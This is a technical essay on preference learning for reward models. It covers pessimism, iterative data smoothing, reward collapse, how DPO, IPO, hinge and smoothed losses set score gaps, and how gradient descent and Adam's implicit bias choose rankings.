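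Zhu and colleagues offer this as one reason that training reward models for one or two epochs works well. But the rule favours options that annotators compared often, whether or not they are the best. An option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons gets 200, while one that won all 50 of its comparisons gets 50.

Early stopping also does not protect a table when each response appears only once, as in most language-model data. After one step, all the winners have the same score and so do all the losers, even though about 27% of the responses are in the wrong group. If early stopping helps a real reward model for this reason, the relevant counts must be of features that many responses share.

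### Subtracting the uncertainty

A more direct remedy is to lower the score of any option that the data tell us little about. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) develops such a method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, for scores that are linear in known features. The method fits the scores as usual, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all scores still compatible with the data. When each option has its own score in a table, this means subtracting a larger margin from options with fewer comparisons.

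In one bandit with four options, the policy from plain maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it gets. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the best option well. The scores in this theory are bounded, so rare comparisons can mislead a policy even when no score is infinite.

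Pessimism can fail when scores are unbounded, because subtracting a finite margin from an infinite score leaves it infinite. In the 2024 bandit tests, the pessimistic method showed both overfitting and overoptimization, and the paper suggests that the unbounded scores were the reason. Calculating the margin for a neural network is also difficult and takes a lot of computation.

### Letting the model change its labels

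Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose instead, changes the labels during training. Each comparison starts with its human label y, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the first option and 0 otherwise. Every epoch then makes two updates:

parameters: θ ← θ − α · (gradient of the logistic loss under the current labels)

labels: y ← (1 − β) · y + β · σ(gap)

θ is the reward model's parameters, the gap is the first option's score minus the second's after the parameter update, and β sets how far each label moves towards the model's own prediction. Fixed label smoothing softens all labels by the same amount. *GRAM* (2025) uses it, with small gains in accuracy.

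The method relies on labels and score gaps changing at different rates. Labels move at rate β for every pair, but a pair's score gap moves at a rate proportional to α times the pair's share of the dataset. With suitable step sizes, a common pair's gap settles near the observed win rate before its labels have changed much. A rare pair's label drifts to a tie while its gap has hardly moved. With β = 0.7 and a gap that stays near zero, a label of 1 becomes 0.65 after one epoch, 0.55 after two and 0.51 after three, which the near-zero gap already fits almost exactly.

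Theorem 3.3 guarantees that the predicted probability for a common pair is close to the observed win rate if training stops while the labels have barely moved. The paper also concludes that running the method to its end would make all scores equal, but this doesn't match the algorithm as written. The proof labels a pair's wins y and its losses 1 − y, whereas the update rule moves all the pair's labels towards the same prediction. Once every label equals its prediction, the gradient is zero whatever the scores are, so training can stop at unequal scores.

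For a single comparison, we can calculate the gap at which training stops. Suppose the steps are small and the gap moves ρ times as fast as the label. Both move in proportion to the difference between label and prediction, but in opposite directions, so the gap always equals ρ times the amount the label has dropped. Training ends when the label equals σ(gap). This gives the same equation as the squared penalty above, with strength 1/ρ. A ratio of 1 produces a gap of 0.40, and a ratio of 10 produces 1.63. The annotator again determines the sign of the gap, and the step sizes determine its size.

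### Tests on bandits and language models

Zhu and colleagues first tested iterative data smoothing on bandits with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons, built like the three-option example. Plain maximum likelihood overfitted, while the test loss under smoothing fell and then levelled off. A policy trained on the smoothed scores reached the best option when allowed to move far from its starting point. The plotted results come from one random seed, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons are drawn.

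The language-model tests used prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. A 6-billion-parameter model served as the gold reward model and labelled the pairs at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the response with the lower gold score was sometimes labelled as preferred. The researchers trained explicit reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Those trained with the ordinary loss overfitted early, as mentioned in the previous section, while the test loss of those trained with smoothing kept falling. The researchers then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps for policies trained against the ordinary reward models, but kept rising for those trained against the smoothed ones. On a second dataset,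 of summaries, the reward models differed less in loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly.

Infinite gaps can't explain the PPO results. For both methods, the researchers used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which for the ordinary models came after an epoch or two, before overfitting set in. Nothing in this setup indicates that the models fit their data exactly, yet the policies still overoptimized. Smoothing may have helped partly by shrinking the score gaps. The KL coefficient was 0.001 throughout, and with a fixed coefficient, smaller gaps act like a stronger KL penalty. Rescaling both models' scores to the same spread before PPO would separate this effect from any improvement in the ranking.

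Smoothing can also reverse annotators' preferences. With β = 0.7, the setting in these tests, one label update reverses a preference whenever the model gives the chosen response less than a 29% chance of being preferred. In a tabular model, a rare label can only move towards a tie, unless other comparisons connect the two options. A network can reverse it using what it has learned from other prompts. The reversal corrects an upset if the network has generalized well, but otherwise it discards a valid preference.

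The preprint of *Iterative Data Smoothing* says the "root cause" of both overfitting and overoptimization is that the loss function is inadequate for unevenly covered data. The conference abstract refers more cautiously to "potential reasons", which fits the evidence better. Noise does seem to matter in neural networks. In *CleanRM* (2026), reward models fitted directly to noisy feedback did worst of all the methods tested on three datasets, and on HelpSteer their predictions were worse than a constant guess.

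### What a table leaves out

In a table of scores, a response that annotators never compared keeps its starting score, and a response outside the table has no score. Scoring new responses requires features, such as a text embedding. Sun and colleagues point out that if the score is linear in those features, fitting it becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

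When responses share features, a thousand reliable labels may keep one upset from producing a large score gap if fitting the upset would mean misranking many of the other comparisons. If the upset involves a feature that the other comparisons never vary, the network can fit it without fitting the others any worse, and the error will affect the score of every new response with that feature.

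## Rankings fitted under different losses: when the loss sets the spacing of scores

In the bandit with three options, fitting a single comparison exactly produced an infinite gap. A developer can prevent that by limiting scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The gaps are then finite, but the labels still don't determine their size. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) found that, with scores limited this way, a reward model trained on full rankings until it fits them produces the same distribution of scores for every prompt. The paper calls this reward collapse.

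"Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models" contrasts a request for a short story about a best friend with a question about the capital of New Zealand. Stories vary continuously in quality, so their scores should spread out. Answers to the question about the capital are right or wrong, so their scores should be either high or low. After reward collapse, the scores for both prompts have the same spacing.

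### The same problem for every prompt

Suppose annotators rank n responses to a prompt, and the model gives them scores r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, from best to worst. Training on every pair in the ranking maximizes

the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all i < j, with every score between 0 and 1.

The utility U is an increasing function of the score gap Δ, and the training loss is −U(Δ). For the logistic loss, U(Δ) = log σ(Δ).

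A flexible enough network can fit the scores for each prompt independently, so the training objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt. That problem depends only on the number of responses, the utility U and the permitted range of scores, not on the text of the prompt or responses. If U is strictly concave, meaning that each further increase in a gap between scores adds less utility than the one before, the problem has exactly one solution. Every prompt with n ranked responses therefore gets the same n scores, and the annotators decide only which response gets which score.

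### One ranking of four responses, several sets of scores

With four responses, we can solve the problem by hand. Stretching the scores never lowers an increasing utility, so the best response gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Reversing the ranking and replacing each score s with 1 − s leaves the problem unchanged, so the middle two scores are 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t for some t.

Take U(Δ) = log Δ first. The six gaps are 1, 2t, two of 1/2 − t and two of 1/2 + t. Their logarithms add up to

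2 log(1/4 − t²) + log(2t).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/t = 4t/(1/4 − t²), so t² = 1/20 and t is about 0.224. The four scores are 1, 0.724, 0.276 and 0.

The log-sigmoid utility, U(Δ) = log σ(Δ), gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its slope is 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.269 at a gap of 1. Lowering the second response's score slightly from 1 widens its gap below the first response, which gains 0.5 per unit, but narrows its gaps above the third and fourth, which loses 2 × 0.269 = 0.538 per unit. The second response therefore stays at 1, and by symmetry the third stays at 0. The objective is concave, so no other arrangement does better.

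The human ranking was the same in both cases. The log-sigmoid scores don't fit it exactly, because they tie the first response with the second and the third with the fourth. Scores within this range can fit the ranking exactly, but they have a higher loss.

The log-sigmoid tie holds only while the permitted range of scores is no wider than ln 3, or about 1.10. If scores can run from 0 to 10, the same loss gives 10, 6.68, 3.32 and 0, which are almost evenly spaced.

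| Utility | Permitted scores | Fitted scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| log σ(Δ) | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| log Δ | 0 to 1 | 1, 0.724, 0.276, 0 |
| −1/Δ | 0 to 1 | 1, 0.681, 0.319, 0 |
| log σ(Δ) | 0 to 10 | 1, 0.668, 0.332, 0 |

These differences carry over to a policy trained on the scores. Suppose the four responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1. With the log utility, the policy gives the best response 94% of the probability and the second-best 6%. With the log-sigmoid utility and scores from 0 to 1, it gives each of these two responses 50%.

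Song and colleagues also derive the distribution that scores between 0 and 1 approach as the number of responses grows. For log Δ it is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts 41% of the scores within 0.1 of one end or the other. For −1/Δ it is uniform, which puts 20% there. The log-sigmoid utility leaves about 38% of responses tied at exactly 0 and another 38% tied at exactly 1.

### The length experiment

To test the theory, Song and colleagues built a dataset in which the true reward was the number of words in the response. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset with long answers, and cut each answer to eight different lengths. For questions they designated open-ended, the lengths were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words. For questions they designated concrete, most responses had about 30 or 60 words. They added a sentence to each question so the model could tell which type it was. The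 training set had 8,192 questions and the test set had 16.

They then trained a DeBERTa-v3 reward model with several utilities. With any single utility, the score distributions for the two types of question became more similar as training went on. For both types, Δ pushed the scores to the two ends of the range, and −1/Δ spread them evenly. The same happened on the test questions.

The labels in this experiment had no noise and followed a rule that a network can learn easily, so the model had a good chance of fitting them exactly. Its scores matched the shapes of the predicted solutions, which is evidence that it came close. Human rankings are noisier, and a model trained on them for one epoch may stop long before its scores take on these shapes.

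The proposed remedy is a prompt-aware loss, whose utility function depends on the type of prompt. In the experiment, the loss used Δ for concrete questions and −1/Δ for open-ended ones. Scores for concrete questions moved to the two ends of the range, while scores for open-ended questions spread out.

This works if the developer knows which prompts have one right answer. But the spacing then comes from how the developer classifies the prompts, because the rankings still record only order. A ranking by length, for example, places responses of 59 and 60 words just as far apart as responses of 30 and 60. Annotators could supply the missing information if they were able to mark ties or say how much better one response was.

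### Evidence from ordinary reward models

The closest evidence on reward collapse from human preference data comes from *InfAlign* (2024), though that paper had a different purpose. *InfAlign* used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 responses to each of ten test prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. The shape of the curve varied from prompt to prompt, whereas under complete collapse it would have been the same for all ten.

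That result limits how widely the theory applies but doesn't contradict it. The theory describes training responses that a model has fitted as well as it can, while the result concerns new responses to new prompts. The training data also had only two responses per prompt, and for pairs the theory predicts only that the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected one scores 0. It doesn't predict how the scores of 100 other responses spread out.

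Prompts can also have too little influence in another way. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) describes reward models whose score gap depends mostly on the two responses and hardly changes when a different prompt replaces the original. In reward collapse, the model can read the prompt perfectly well and still has no incentive to space the scores differently. (The word "collapse" has yet another meaning in *ECHO* (2026), where a language model trained on rankings of four picked the top response in 99.5% of unseen lists while its own writing degenerated into one repeated token.)

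### What the gap measures under four losses

For ordinary preference data, the theory predicts that every training pair ends up with the same score gap, Δ, whose size depends on the loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups the common losses into one family, each a function of Δ. Three of them correspond to named methods for training implicit reward models: the logistic loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), the hinge loss to sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), and the squared loss to identity preference optimization (IPO). Label smoothing is a variant of the logistic loss.

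logistic: log(1 + e^(−Δ))

hinge: max(0, m − Δ)

squared: (Δ − m)²

smoothed: −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

Here m is a margin and ε is an assumed rate of flipped labels, both of which the developer chooses.

We compare fitted gaps with the strength of human preference, measured as the Bradley-Terry log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the chosen response. The table gives the gap that minimizes each loss on one isolated pair, with m = 1 and ε = 0.1. The first column of results is for a pair with a single label, and the others are for a pair with so many labels that the recorded share equals p.

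| Loss | One label | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | infinite | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| Hinge | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Smoothed | 2.20 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.82 |

With one label per pair, none of the four score gaps measures how strongly people prefer one response to the other. When each pair has many labels, the logistic gap equals the log-odds of p, the fraction of labels favoring a response, and the squared and smoothed gaps are different increasing functions of p. The hinge gap is 1 whatever the size of the majority, so it doesn't reflect the strength of the preference even with more labels.

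Under logistic loss, the score gap for a pair with a single label depends on how long the network has trained and how easily it can separate the two responses.

Hinge loss is zero for a pair once the chosen response outscores the rejected one by at least the margin m, so the pair stops pushing its own gap wider. Some gaps will still exceed m, because changing the weights to fit one pair also changes the gaps of others. If m is 1, a gap equal to the margin matches the log-odds only when about 73% of people prefer the chosen response.

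Tang and colleagues note that on separable data, the hinge loss finds the boundary with the largest margin. Support vector machines, the classical method that uses this loss, find that boundary because they also penalize large weights. Without such a penalty, every scoring function whose gaps are all at least m has zero loss, and which one training finds depends on the optimizer.

Squared loss penalizes a score gap above the target m as much as one equally far below it. With a single label per pair, it pulls the gap towards m whether annotators' preference is strong or slight. With many labels per pair, the fitted gap is (2p − 1)m, which rises linearly with the preference rate p. For m = 2, this gap nearly equals the log-odds when opinion is close to evenly split, but it can never exceed 2, while the log-odds have no upper limit.

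Since log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ, the smoothed loss equals the ordinary logistic loss plus εΔ, a penalty proportional to the score gap Δ. *GRAM* similarly splits the loss into a Bradley-Terry term and a regularization term. The smoothed loss is lowest where 1 − σ(Δ) = ε, which gives Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε). At a 10% flip rate, this gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, for every pair. That value is correct for a pair on which exactly 90% of people agree.

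### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to stop infinite rewards from overwhelming the KL penalty when labels look certain. IPO replaces the usual reward with one that can't exceed 1, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative.

The result is a squared loss on an implicit reward model. Let h be that model's score gap before scaling by β. IPO minimizes

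(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The target gap is 1/(2τ) for every comparison, so the developer sets it when choosing τ.

If the reference model gives two responses 50% each and everyone prefers the same one, the IPO policy gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. DPO would drive that probability to 100% at any τ. IPO gives the developer back control over how far the policy moves, but that distance still doesn't measure human preference.

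The researchers also trained both methods on three options, with one comparison for each pair and no cycle. IPO kept the policy close to the uniform reference when τ was large. No set of scores can meet the squared loss's target on all three comparisons, because if the best option is one target gap above the second and the second is one target gap above the third, then the best is two above the third. The least-squares solution makes each gap between neighbours two thirds of the target and the gap between the best and the third four thirds. At τ = 1, this gives the three options probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

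When squared loss uses the same target difference for every pair, the scores for a full ranking of four responses end up evenly spaced, with neighbours half the target apart. The model ranks every pair correctly, although its loss can't reach zero. Under this loss, a ranking reveals something about strength of preference, since the best response beats the worst by more than it beats the second. But the even spacing comes from the shared target and may not match the judgment of a human, who might see two excellent responses and two terrible ones.

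A policy can also fit the implicit scores exactly and still favour the wrong response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the IPO target is relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, and the target gap is 2. A policy that hits this target still makes the rejected response about 13.5 times as likely. To favour the chosen response on every pair, the policy needs a target gap large enough to overcome the reference model's bias on each one.

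### Two ways to assume that 10% of labels are wrong

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, the smoothed version of DPO, in 2023. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes the method's target as a preference probability of 1 − ε. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) notes that, for an implicit reward model, training converges to a fixed distance from the reference model.

The gap of 2.2 depends on how ε enters the loss as well as on how often annotators mislabel pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) distinguishes two losses that use ε differently. If each label is flipped with probability ε, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), and the corresponding loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. The smoothed loss instead averages the negative logarithms of σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), with weights 1 − ε and ε, which gives an upper bound on the noisy-label loss.

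On a single comparison, the noisy-label loss keeps falling towards −log 0.9, or about 0.105, as the gap Δ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2. Both losses assume that 10% of labels are wrong, but they interpret Δ differently. The noisy-label loss treats Δ as the preference before any flipping, and a single label doesn't limit how strong that preference was. The smoothed loss fits Δ so that it predicts the recorded label with 90% probability.

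When a pair has many labels, label smoothing can make an accurate score gap less accurate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same shift in the best gap for DPO that random label swaps cause in an explicit reward model. Smoothing clean labels by 10% has exactly the same effect as flipping 10% of them. If the true preference rate is 80%, either one lowers the gap from 1.39 to 1.05.

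A gap that matches the labels doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a case where the conservative loss fitted the data distribution accurately, but the resulting policy gave its highest probability to low-reward responses. In the same case, ordinary DPO put probability on high-reward responses.

### When the choice of loss matters in practice

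Tang and colleagues trained policies with several of these losses in a controlled setting with a known measure of quality. Performance rose and then fell as optimization went on, and the losses gave similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference model. The best β differed considerably from loss to loss. The losses also performed similarly on a summarization task once β was tuned.

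The theory of single-label pairs could explain the similar performance. If a loss gives every training pair the same gap, switching to another loss mostly changes the size of that gap, and tuning β can compensate. Tuning can't correct differences in how the losses space the scores of several responses to one prompt, such as 1, 0.724, 0.276, 0 versus 1, 1, 0, 0. But the experiments don't establish that the models reached the gaps in the table, so the similar performance could have other causes.

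*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* gives stronger evidence that the loss matters. It found that label smoothing reduced overfitting on pairs with strong preferences, and that an adaptive margin, which varies from pair to pair, helped on nearly all its preference data. *AMaPO* (2025) lists other methods of this kind, including one that sets each pair's margin to the difference between two scores from a separate reward model, so the spacing can be no better than that model's scores.

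### Asking people how much better a response is

Some datasets record how strong each preference is. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators rate each comparison on a seven-level scale, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* compares three earlier ways of using such labels with a new one.

Llama 2 subtracts a margin m from the score gap Δ inside the logistic loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences, and HelpSteer2 multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3. Neither loss reaches a minimum at a finite gap on a pair that the model can fit exactly, because both log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) and the multiplied loss keep falling as Δ grows. The margin and the multiplier affect how fast the gaps grow, so they matter if training stops early.

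The third approach assigns a soft label to each level, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. These correspond to finite gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The annotators determine which pairs get the larger gaps, but the developer sets the size of the gaps by picking the percentages.

The new method learns the boundaries between levels from the data. It divides the line of possible score gaps into seven intervals with six thresholds. The probability of a level is

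σ(upper threshold − Δ) − σ(lower threshold − Δ),

and training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the recorded levels probable.

Strength labels constrain the gaps between scores much more than binary labels do, since a pair marked "much better" needs a larger gap than one marked "slightly better", but they don't fix the overall scale. For example, if a pair has a gap of 1.5 and its correct interval runs from 1 to 2, the model gives the correct level a probability of 24%. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by ten raises that probability to 99%. The paper proves that if every comparison falls in its correct interval, scaling up always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is optimal.

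To fix the scale, the researchers added λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HelpSteer3 with λ at 0, 0.1 and 1. Without the penalty, the thresholds and the gap between chosen and rejected scores grew throughout training. With either penalty, both levelled off, and chosen training responses settled at scores of roughly 0 to 2 and rejected ones at roughly −2 to −4. λ sets the overall scale of these gaps, while their relative sizes come from the labels.

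The researchers present the growth at λ = 0 as confirmation of the theorem, but the model probably didn't meet the theorem's condition. In the run for which they report training accuracy, the model placed about 85% of comparisons in the correct interval. Misplaced comparisons add more to the loss as the scale grows, so they can eventually stop the growth. The scores may have been approaching a large but finite value, or the network may have been fitting more comparisons as training continued.

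The learned gaps carry information about strength. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, the new method predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. With thresholds fitted to their frozen scores, models trained with the three older methods predicted the exact level at most 16% of the time and came within one level at most 49% of the time.

The sizes of the models' errors are harder to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps all of the new model's scores small. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark, a plain Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs by an average of 3.83 points, while the new model misranked 282 by an average of 0.50. The paper treats the smaller errors as a sign of better calibration, but dividing any model's scores by ten would shrink its average error tenfold. Comparing each model's errors with its own typical score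 gap would separate the effect of better calibration from that of smaller scores.

The noise tests have a similar limitation. Moving every label up or down one level hardly changed average RewardBench accuracy, which was 84.6% compared with 84.3% for clean labels. But a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie and cannot reverse it, and RewardBench checks only the order of responses. Replacing labels at random lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. The paper describes the result with a quarter replaced as matching the clean baseline, which is true on its other benchmark, RM-Bench, but not on RewardBench. Each result comes from one random seed, and accuracy under the milder shifts ranged from 80.8% to 82.9%, so a drop of four points may partly be chance.

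## A linear score trained by gradient descent: when the optimizer chooses the ranking

The losses in the previous section changed the spacing of scores, while the choice of optimizer can change their order, at least for responses that nobody compared. The simplest case is a linear score on a fixed representation. A frozen pretrained network turns a prompt and response into a vector h, and the score is the inner product w · h, where w is a vector of learned weights. Razin and colleagues note that reward models with a frozen network have performed competitively, so this case also has practical relevance.

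The difference vector z = h⁺ − h⁻ is the chosen response's vector minus the rejected one's, and the score gap is w · z. A weight vector w fits the data exactly if w · z > 0 for every comparison.

Suppose the representation has only two entries, quality and length, and the judges go by quality alone. In one comparison the chosen response is 1 unit better and 3 units longer, so the difference vector is (1, 3). In the other it is 1 unit better and 2 units longer, which gives (1, 2). Three optimizers start from zero weights:

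- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its entry in the gradient.
- Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss.
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. Here that is always length, because the length differences are two and three times the quality differences.

The table shows the rule each one approaches, scaled so that the smallest training gap is 1. It also shows the gap each rule assigns to a new pair, (1.5, −1), in which the first response is 1.5 units better and 1 unit shorter.

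| Rule | Weights (quality, length) | Gap on (1, 3) | Gap on (1, 2) | Gap on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.4 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 1.33 | 1 | +0.17 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

All four rules fit both labels, but the scores learned by gradient descent and coordinate descent rank the worse response higher in the new pair. Sign descent gets this pair right only because the quality difference is larger than the length difference. On (0.5, −1), its gap would be −0.17, even though the judges would still prefer the first response.

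### Why gradient descent ends at the maximum margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights after t steps on separable data are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every comparison a gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ, the maximum-margin direction.

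The first step is to show that the weights must grow without bound. Each comparison adds its difference vector z, scaled by 1 − σ(gap), to the update. Any weight vector that fits the data has a positive inner product with every z, and so with the sum of these scaled vectors, which therefore can't be zero at any finite weights. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate drives the sum towards zero, which is only possible if every gap goes to infinity.

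Once gaps are large, a push has strength close to e^(−gap). A comparison with a gap of 10 pushes about 55 times as hard as one with a gap of 14. If the weights double, the gaps become 20 and 28, and the ratio rises to about 3,000. Eventually almost all the push comes from the comparisons with the smallest gap, which are called support vectors.

Since the weights are the accumulated pushes, their limiting direction is a weighted sum of support vectors:

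ŵ = Σ αₙ zₙ, with αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 for any comparison whose gap is above 1.

These are the optimality conditions for the shortest vector with all gaps at least 1. That problem is convex, so a vector that meets the conditions is the solution. In the example, (0.2, 0.4) is 0.2 times (1, 2), and the comparison (1, 3) has zero weight because its gap, 1.4, is greater than 1.

The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If the smallest gap after t steps is about log t, its push is about e^(−log t) = 1/t, and the pushes over those t steps add up to about log t again.

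The learning rate and the starting weights don't affect this limit. Momentum didn't change it in Soudry and colleagues' experiments, and later work extended the result to random batches of any size.

The shape of the loss does matter. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, show that losses with an exponential tail lead to the maximum-margin direction, while losses that fall like a power of the gap can lead to a direction with a poor margin. Comparisons with large gaps then keep a fixed share of the push. For a loss that falls like 1/gap, the weight on length in the example ends up 2.33 times the weight on quality, compared with exactly 2 for the logistic loss. (Losses with a finite target stop the growth altogether.)

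A model can have a large margin without having learned the judges' rule. The smallest gap, divided by the length of the weight vector, is 2.24 for the gradient descent solution and 1 for the judges' rule.

### Other optimizers, other margins

The three trained rules in the table are all maximum-margin solutions, but each uses a different norm to measure the size of the weights. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest relative to the step's size in a chosen norm. They proved that, for the exponential loss and small enough steps, the margin measured in that norm approaches its maximum from any starting point. Their argument extends to the logistic loss.

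With the Euclidean norm, steepest descent is gradient descent. With the sum of absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm), it is coordinate descent, and (0, 0.5) has the smallest ℓ1 norm of any weights that make both gaps at least 1. With the largest absolute weight (the ℓ∞ norm), steepest descent moves every weight by the same amount, as sign descent does. The result is (1/3, 1/3), because a gap of 1 on (1, 2) requires at least one weight of 1/3 or more.

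AdaGrad has no rule like this, because the final direction of its weights can depend on their starting values and the learning rate. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data, so early gradients keep affecting how later ones are scaled.

### How slowly the direction settles

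The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. In the quality-and-length example, gradient descent starts with 2.5 times as much weight on length as on quality, and this ratio converges to 2. With a learning rate of 1 on the average loss, the ratio is still about 2.24 after a thousand steps, when the loss is 0.0002, and about 2.13 after a million steps.

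More comparisons slow convergence further. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves that with n training examples and a constant learning rate, the error in direction after t updates is at most of order ln n / ln t, and that no better general rate is possible. For the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, ln n is 12.0. After 7,500 updates, or about three epochs at a batch size of 64, ln t is only 8.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper also shows that for the exponential loss, learning rates that grow as the loss falls reduce the error much faster, to order ln n / t.

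Because convergence is slow, a model can keep changing long after it fits every label. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training error fell from 4% to zero and its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Over the same period, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem predicts such a rise, because if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as log t.

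### What is proved for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. It also adds a small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the denominator for stability. When gradients change slowly and are much larger than ε, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

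Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam without ε approaches the ℓ∞ maximum margin. Unless the learning rate falls as fast as 1/t, it does so in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent approaches its own limit. Earlier work had found that Adam with any positive ε approaches the Euclidean maximum margin instead. Gradients on separable data eventually become far smaller than ε, so the denominator in Adam's update becomes nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent.

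Both results can be right because they describe different stages of training. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out the timing for learning rates that decay like t^(−a). When a is between 1/3 and 1, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε), when the weights are still close to the ℓ∞ solution. Moving the weights a fixed distance towards the Euclidean maximum margin takes far longer, with the number of steps growing like a power of 1/ε.

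In the quality-and-length example, the order of the new pair therefore reverses during training, as its score difference goes from +0.17 under the sign-like updates to −0.1 in the final limit. Both training labels stay fitted throughout. By a rough calculation with full batches, a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the default ε, the sign-like stage ends at 600,000 steps and the reversal comes at around 10¹⁷ steps, so no developer would see it here. Fan and Szepesvári note that the later change can improve or worsen generalization, depending on the data, and in this example it makes the ranking worse.

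Batch size complicates matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* gives the clearest warning:

 in the paper's 2025 experiments on Gaussian data, Adam with full batches approached the ℓ∞ direction, but Adam with one example per batch ended up closer to the Euclidean one. For one class of datasets, the paper proves that the one-example version reaches the Euclidean maximum margin exactly. Reward models train on batches of dozens to about a thousand comparisons, and neither extreme tells us which limit applies to them.

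### From a linear layer to a deep network

Training a reward model usually updates the whole network, not just the last layer. The main theorems for deep networks cover homogeneous ones, in which multiplying every weight by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Work from 2019 and 2020 showed that, under gradient descent, the weights of such networks converge in direction to a stationary point of the margin problem. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not have the largest margin, because the problem is no longer convex.

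*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to several momentum methods. For Adam without ε, the relevant margin is again the ℓ∞ margin. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix, and its margin is based on the largest singular value of each matrix. The proofs assume a decaying learning rate, a smooth network, and weights whose direction converges with a positive margin.

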